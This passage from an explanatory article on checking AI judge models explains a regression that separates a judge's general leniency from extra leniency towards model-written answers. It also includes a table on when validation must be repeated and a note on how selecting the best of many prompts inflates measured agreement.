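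Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, proposed a more statistical approach in *Skewed Score* (2025). They fit a single model to all the scores, from people and judges alike, and estimate how each score depends on who graded the text and on features of the text, such as its length or author. A simple version for the legal answers would be

$$\text{score} = q + \alpha J + \gamma J M + \text{error}$$

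where $q$ is the quality of the answer according to the reviewers, $J$ is 1 for a score from the judge and 0 for one from a person, and $M$ is 1 for a model-written answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's general leniency, $\alpha$, would be about 6.8 points, and its additional leniency towards model-written answers, $\gamma$, about 11.4.

A single measure of agreement would combine these two biases, which have different consequences. General leniency affects which reports reach a pass mark but not how systems rank. Extra leniency towards models would distort any comparison between human and AI work. The approach also gives a margin of error for each bias, which shows when the sample is too small to support a conclusion. It requires more statistical skill than Google's checks, and it still needs human scores for the same kind of text.

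### When to repeat the check

A validation result applies to one combination of judge, prompt, criteria and writer model. How much work a repeat takes depends on which of these has changed:

| What has changed | What the team can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, its prompt or its software | Reports and human ratings | Run the new judge on the same reports |
| The writer model or the kind of report | The criteria | Collect new reports and have people rate them |
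| The criteria | Reports | Have people rate the reports again |

Checking a new judge therefore takes less work than rechecking the existing judge after the writer model is replaced. The recheck is still needed, even though the judge hasn't changed, because a new writer model can make errors that were rare in the old reports and that nobody has tested the judge on.

Reusing the same ratings to compare many prompts can also overstate how well the best one agrees with the analysts. Suppose the consultancy tests ten prompts on its 200 rated reports and keeps the one with the highest agreement. If all ten had a true agreement of 71% and their errors were independent, the winner would still appear to reach about 76%. The consultancy should therefore set aside some rated reports and use them only to test the winner.
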